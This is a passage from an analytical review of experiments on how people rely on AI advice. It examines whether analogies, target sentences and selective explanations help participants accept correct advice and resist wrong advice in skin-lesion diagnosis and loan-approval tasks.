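The experiment found no evidence that analogies helped people resist wrong AI advice. RSR, which measures how often people resisted it, did not differ significantly between conditions (p = 0.187). It averaged 0.39 with analogies, 0.35 with target sentences alone and 0.48 with concept-level explanations. All three averages are below 0.5, so participants who started with the right answer usually gave it up when the AI contradicted them.

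The results for the four images with wrong advice, pooled over all conditions, show how much damage the advice did:

| Correct label | AI's answer | Correct before advice | Correct after advice | Confidence before | Confidence after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malignant | Benign | 52.5% | 30.4% | −0.05 | 0.29 |
| Malignant | Benign | 38.6% | 28.2% | 0.00 | 0.38 |
| Benign | Malignant | 37.9% | 18.6% | 0.26 | 0.61 |
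| Benign | Malignant | 31.1% | 10.0% | −0.03 | 0.71 |

Participants' accuracy fell on all four images, while their confidence (rated from −2 to 2) rose. For the two malignant lesions that the AI called benign, about 70% of participants ended up missing the cancer.

Participants' final answers matched the AI's about 80% of the time when it was right and 78% when it was wrong. One image lowers the first figure. Only 4.3% of participants initially classified it correctly, and most did not accept the AI's correction. Without that image, participants agreed with correct advice about 85% of the time, still not far above the 78% for wrong advice.

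### Better judgement or more switching?

Gaole He and colleagues concluded that target sentences promote appropriate reliance by reducing under-reliance, but warned that the sentences may also cause over-reliance. Whether the higher RAIR is an improvement depends on why people switched. Switching more often to an AI that is usually right would raise RAIR even if people couldn't tell good advice from bad. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a review of how researchers measure reliance, treats that ability as essential.

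The data fit this less flattering explanation well. If people switched without regard to whether the AI was right, RAIR would equal the share of disagreements in which they switched, and RSR would equal the share in which they did not. With target sentences, participants switched in 67% of disagreements, which predicts a RAIR of 0.67 and an RSR of 0.33. The actual values were 0.70 and 0.35. With analogies, they switched in 55%, which predicts 0.55 and 0.45. The actual values were 0.54 and 0.39. Target sentences seem mainly to have made people more willing to switch, and analogies seem to have removed that increase. The evidence is only suggestive, because switching did not differ significantly between conditions (p = 0.078).

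Final accuracy points the same way. Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2025), in *AI Reliance and Decision Quality*, derived the accuracy to expect from people who cannot tell correct advice from incorrect advice on a task with two possible answers:

expected accuracy = (agreement × AI accuracy) + (1 − agreement) × (1 − AI accuracy)

With target sentences, agreement was 0.83 and the AI's accuracy was 0.714, so the expected accuracy is 0.64, and participants achieved 0.65. The same calculation for the other conditions gives values within three percentage points of the actual results. As Schoeffer and colleagues point out, accuracy rises with agreement whenever the AI is right more than half the time, even if users cannot spot its mistakes.

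The best argument that people's judgement improved is that RAIR rose without a significant fall in RSR. Schemmer and colleagues made the same argument about their own experiment, in which 200 people judged whether hotel reviews were fake. Highlighting the words that influenced the AI raised RAIR from 30% to 39%, while RSR barely changed, from 72% to 69%. They inferred that people had not simply followed the AI more often, since that would have lowered RSR significantly.

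This reasoning is weaker for the skin-lesion experiment. Schemmer and colleagues gave wrong advice on 8 of 16 reviews, but He and colleagues gave it on only 4 of 14 images. Participants were initially right on an average of 1.6 of those four, and about one in eight would have been right on none, so RSR could not have been calculated for them. With so few cases, the experiment could easily have failed to detect a real fall in RSR.

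A better test is whether an explanation changes people's agreement more when the advice is correct than when it is wrong. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) found that explanations raised appropriate reliance by 2.1 to 3.8 percentage points, then applied this test. The effect on agreement did not differ significantly between correct and wrong advice, and the paper cautions against concluding that explanations helped people tell the two apart, even though people overrode wrong advice about equally often with explanations (37.7%) and without them (40.0%). Gaole He and colleagues did not report this test for target sentences or analogies. Others could run it on the participants' decisions, which He, Balayn and colleagues (2025) released as *User Interaction Dataset for JAIR 2024 paper*.

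## Why the analogies did not help: participants' reports and a loan experiment

After the last image of the skin-lesion experiment, He and colleagues asked participants how helpful the analogies had been, and why. Of those who saw an analogy with every explanation, 24.5% found the analogies at least somewhat helpful, compared with 51.6% of those who could call one up with a button. The concept-level explanations were more popular, rated positively by 61.8% of the people who received them.

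### What participants complained about

The most common complaint, at 22.9%, was that participants could not connect the everyday comparison to the medical concept. Another 18.6% wrote that the analogies made no sense, 14.3% that the things compared were irrelevant, 12.9% that they did not understand the analogies, and 10% that the analogies were unnecessary. These percentages fit a base of the 70 participants who did not rate the analogies as helpful, so about 16 people made the most common complaint.

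One participant objected that the analogies did not explain the medical concepts and were "essentially saying water is wet". Another found it condescending to be given an analogy for something straightforward. Both comments reflect the study's design, in which random matching left no link between beaks and streaks.

Participants who found the analogies helpful also trusted the system more, with correlations of 0.29 to 0.37 on four trust scales, but their ratings did not correlate significantly with any measure of reliance. Such gaps between ratings and behaviour are common. *Annie, Are You Okay?* (2026) cites a study in which radiologists rated identical advice less favourably when it was labelled as coming from AI, although the label changed neither their accuracy nor their reliance. Self-reports can match behaviour more closely when the question is more directly about that behaviour. In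 *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), people's ratings of their own reliance on an AI system correlated at 0.43 with how often they followed its advice, but only at 0.26 with how often they used its explanations. The skin-lesion participants rated how helpful the analogies were, which is a less direct measure of what they did.

Participants' complaints are therefore good evidence of what annoyed or confused them, but only weak evidence of why they accepted or rejected the advice, since few people can reconstruct their reasons for 14 separate decisions afterwards.

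### Why the on-request figure is weaker than it looks

He and colleagues suggest that offering analogies on request may be a good design. The difference in ratings is probably real, because the researchers assigned people to the two groups at random and a gap this large would rarely arise by chance (a simple test gives p ≈ 0.003). But one group had to view dozens of analogies whether they wanted them or not, while the other saw only those they asked for, so the higher rating may simply mean that people dislike interruptions.

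The paper does not report how often participants clicked the button, so some of the favourable ratings may come from people who saw few analogies or none. The group with the button did not use the advice significantly better than the group that always saw analogies, and it took the longest.

### A loan experiment with better-known comparisons

Random matching cannot explain the result of an earlier experiment, because He and colleagues (2023) chose every analogy in it by hand. Participants decided whether to approve loan applications, using 12 details such as income, credit history and loan size. The analogies explained the AI's overall accuracy rather than a single piece of evidence. The researchers wanted to know whether people rely too little on AI because they do not understand what a stated accuracy means.

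Each of the 281 participants judged ten loan applications, first alone and then with the AI's advice. One group of 87 saw only the advice. Another 92 also read that the system was 75% accurate. The remaining 102 read the percentage and that the system was about as reliable as one of three things: a five-day weather forecast, the punctuality of French trains, or the AstraZeneca vaccine's protection against Covid.

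Neither the percentage nor the analogies had a significant effect on any measure of reliance. The paper gives averages by participants' skill with numbers instead of by condition. Across those groups, people switched to the AI's answer in 39% to 44% of disagreements. RAIR (uptake of correct advice) ranged from 0.35 to 0.41, and RSR (resistance to wrong advice) ranged from 0.35 to 0.44.

Final accuracy did differ. The analogy group got 48% of the applications right, compared with 54% for advice alone and 55% for advice with the percentage (p = 0.003). The cause is unclear because final accuracy depends partly on first answers, which participants gave before seeing the advice for that case, and the paper does not report those by condition. Its discussion refers to a decline in reliance in the analogy group, but the results show no significant decline.

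#### Was the AI really 75% accurate?

The system could not have been exactly 75% accurate on ten cases, and the paper gives two different figures for its actual accuracy. When the researchers describe how they chose the cases, they list six correct predictions and four wrong ones. In the results section, they report seven correct out of ten and call this consistent with 75%.

The published error figures support seven. Participants got 48% of their final decisions wrong, and just under half of those errors came from agreeing with wrong advice. Overall, they agreed with the AI about 70% of the time. Those three numbers are enough to reconstruct the rest:

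| Share of all final decisions | AI right | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Participant agreed with the AI | 46% | 24% |
| Participant disagreed with the AI | 24% | 6% |

The right-hand column adds up to 30%, so the AI was right about 70% of the time. Both kinds of error occurred on every application, so the advice on each one must have varied between participants.

The five-point shortfall probably made little difference, because ten cases are too few for anyone to notice it. More seriously, the table shows that participants agreed with about two-thirds of the correct advice and four-fifths of the wrong advice. The choice of cases helps explain this. In a pilot, 20 people working alone got only 43% of the applications right, and 20% of those the researchers expected to be difficult, so people's first answers often matched the AI's mistakes.

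An analogy for overall accuracy could not have fixed this, because it is the same for every application and does not show which advice is wrong. Someone who fully understood the percentage, and knew that their own judgement was worse than a coin toss, would have followed the AI every time, even when it was wrong, and scored about 70%, well above every group in the experiment.

#### The follow-up with 248 people

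The researchers ran a second study to check whether people's feelings about trains, forecasts or vaccines had obscured an effect. Each participant saw all three analogies, with four loan applications for each. The AI was wrong on exactly one application in every four, so this time its accuracy matched the stated 75%.

Participants rated their familiarity with the French trains at 1.70 out of 6, compared with 5.08 for weather forecasts and 4.65 for the vaccine, but their reliance on the AI was similar with all three analogies. The differences were not significant for agreement with the AI (p = 0.91), RAIR (p = 0.73) or RSR (p = 0.24). Since everyone saw analogies throughout, this study cannot show whether having an analogy is better than having none, although the paper treats it as confirming the first result.

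### Poor or implausible analogies

The complaints about skin lesions suggest that poor matching may be one reason the analogies did not help, but the loan experiment suggests that it is not the only one. In that experiment, a familiar comparison improved people's opinions. On a five-point scale, participants in the first study rated the usefulness of the weather analogy at 3.74 and the train analogy at 2.42. Those who knew the subject of their analogy well also felt that they understood the system better, but neither effect carried over to participants' decisions.

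A better explanation for why the analogies did not help is that they gave participants no information they could use to spot an error. In the loan experiment, 14 of the 57 people who disliked the analogies wrote that the percentage was clear enough by itself. The skin-lesion analogies likewise repeated the strength of evidence already given in the sentence they were meant to explain.

Adding analogies to the target sentences lowered RAIR in the skin-lesion experiment, which redundancy does not explain. He and colleagues (2024) propose that people take a plausible explanation as a sign that a decision is correct, so an implausible analogy made them distrust good advice. One participant in the loan experiment similarly wrote that they did not trust long-range weather forecasts and so did not trust the system either.

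This account correctly predicts the lower RAIR, but the evidence for its claim about trust is mixed. If finding the analogies unhelpful had led people to reject advice, the helpfulness ratings should have correlated with reliance, and they did not. The skin-lesion paper is also inconsistent about trust. Its text reports no significant difference between conditions, but its table shows one for trust in the developers' intentions (p = 0.002), and the paper does not report which groups differed. In the loan experiment, none of the four trust scales differed between conditions.

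### Intuition and overconfidence

When asked how they had decided, 68 of the 280 skin-lesion participants mentioned intuition, slightly more than the 62 who mentioned the AI's advice. One participant relied entirely on instinct and labelled a lesion malignant if the picture made them uncomfortable. Gaole He and colleagues think intuition played a critical role in how participants relied on the AI.

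In *Understanding the Role of Human Intuition on Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making*, Chen, Liao and colleagues (2023) studied how this happens by asking 26 people to think aloud while using AI advice. Participants overrode the AI when they had a strong sense of the right answer, when the explanation relied on a feature they thought irrelevant, or when they recognised a situation that AI handles badly. Explanations that scored each feature increased over-reliance. Showing two similar past cases, with the AI's predictions and the true answers, reduced over-reliance and helped people outperform both the AI and their own unaided judgement.

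These findings suggest that the skin-lesion analogies gave participants nothing they could use to judge a lesion. Few laypeople have any intuition about "type 1 streaks", so they had no basis for challenging the AI's evidence, and intuitions about birds and beaks don't help with that. Similar past cases would at least have given them something to compare with the picture. But participants in every condition could use their intuition, so intuition alone cannot explain why those who saw analogies accepted correct advice less often than those who saw only the target sentences.

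For the loan experiment, He and colleagues favoured a different explanation, that people overrated their own skill and the analogies made them more aware that the AI could be wrong. They did not ask participants to estimate their scores, so the experiment did not test whether people overrated themselves. *Knowing About Knowing* tested this with 249 people, who answered logic questions with AI advice and then guessed how many of the first six they had got right. Those who overestimated their score had a RAIR of 0.27, compared with 0.58 for those who judged it accurately.

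The method itself produced part of that difference. Participants were scored on their final answers, so those who rejected correct advice scored lower and were more likely to be classed as overestimators. A tutorial with feedback made people's estimates more accurate, but its effect on reliance was doubtful. RAIR rose from 0.24 to 0.36 among overestimators, which was not significant after correction, and fell from 0.68 to 0.45 among underestimators. Both groups would probably have moved towards the average without a tutorial, because the researchers had grouped them by first-round results that were unusually bad or good.

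Overconfidence is also a poor explanation for the results of the skin-lesion experiment. Before seeing the AI's advice, participants' average confidence was close to the midpoint of the scale on most images, and they usually gave up correct answers when the AI disagreed. The clearest exception is the benign lesion that nearly everyone got wrong at first and most still got wrong after the AI's correct advice. Their initial confidence on it was 0.93 on a scale from −2 to 2, the highest for any image.

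### An illusion of understanding

In the summary of his 2025 dissertation, Gaole He warns that analogies may cause over-reliance through an illusion of explanatory depth. In the concluding chapter, he instead links implausible analogies to under-reliance.

The skin-lesion data fit the concluding chapter better. Participants who read analogies switched to the AI's answer less often than those who read only the target sentences, and they resisted wrong advice about as often. If the analogies had given them a false sense of understanding, they should have switched more often. Ratings of the system's understandability also did not differ significantly between conditions (p = 0.769).

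Another experiment in the dissertation gives stronger evidence of over-reliance. In it, 306 people judged loan applications using either a dashboard of explanations or a conversational interface. Those who used the conversational interface tended to rely more on the AI, including when it was wrong. A version built on a large language model increased over-reliance further and left users with a worse understanding of how the AI decided. The summary groups conversational interfaces with analogies, but only the interfaces produced the pattern it describes. A more convincing set of analogies might still create an illusion of understanding. To find out, researchers would have to compare how well people think they understand the system with how well they actually understand it.

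### Showing explanations selectively

Gaole He and colleagues recommended giving analogies selectively and adapting them to the user. Srinivasan and Thomason (2026), in *Adjust for Trust*, tested a form of selective explanation that used ordinary reasons instead of analogies. Laypeople each answered 30 science questions, and doctors each diagnosed 30 patients from written symptoms. After every problem, participants learned the correct answer and rated their trust in the AI from 0 to 10.

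People rejected correct advice more often when their trust was low and accepted wrong advice more often when it was high. Doctors accepted 26% of the AI's misdiagnoses when their trust was high, compared with 8% when it was lower. The researchers therefore showed reasons for the AI's answer only when trust was below 5. At those times, under-reliance fell by 13% to 31% and accuracy rose by 10% to 19%, compared with giving no explanations. Showing the same kind of explanation every time helped less and made the doctors less accurate.

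The researchers showed people whose trust was above 8 reasons why the AI might be wrong, which reduced over-reliance by 10% to 23%. In a separate test on the science questions, making people wait ten seconds before deciding also reduced over-reliance. The two kinds of explanation worked well together, and the approach also helped when a real language model replaced the simulated assistant.

These results support selective explanation in general, but they are not evidence that the "Clarify" button would work. Srinivasan and Thomason's system decided when to intervene, whereas the button depends on users noticing that they need help, and a user who trusts wrong advice has no reason to click. Their system also presented arguments against the AI's answer, which give an over-trusting user a reason to reconsider that a comparison to birds and beaks does not.

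The experiments were small, with 20 or 30 people per condition. The low-trust comparisons also need some caution, because an explanation can change later trust, so the moments of low trust may not be equivalent across groups. The method would also be hard to apply in practice, because it relied on people reporting their trust after every case and learning whether the AI had been right, which a patient with a skin lesion might not find out for weeks. When Srinivasan and Thomason tried to infer trust from the interaction alone, their estimates correlated with reported trust at only 0.25 to 0.51 and were poor at detecting when trust was very low or high.

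### Would personal analogies work better?

The case for personalised analogies is weaker. The follow-up loan study comes closest to testing them, because the same people saw analogies to subjects they knew well and subjects they hardly knew. If personalisation improved reliance, people should have used the advice better when they knew the subject. Yet no correlation between the reliance measures and a person's familiarity with the subject, trust in it or confidence about it exceeded 0.09. Personalising analogies in this way would probably make them more popular without improving decisions.

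This does not rule out benefits in other tasks, particularly those involving concepts that are harder to understand than percentages, such as cribriform glands. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) found that the value of AI support depends on the task. Its first study revealed the AI's prediction and explanation in separate stages to isolate the effect of each, a method that would also suit analogies. Adding a stage for the target sentence and another for a personalised analogy would show whether the analogy changed anyone's decision, and whether it did so more often when the AI was wrong.
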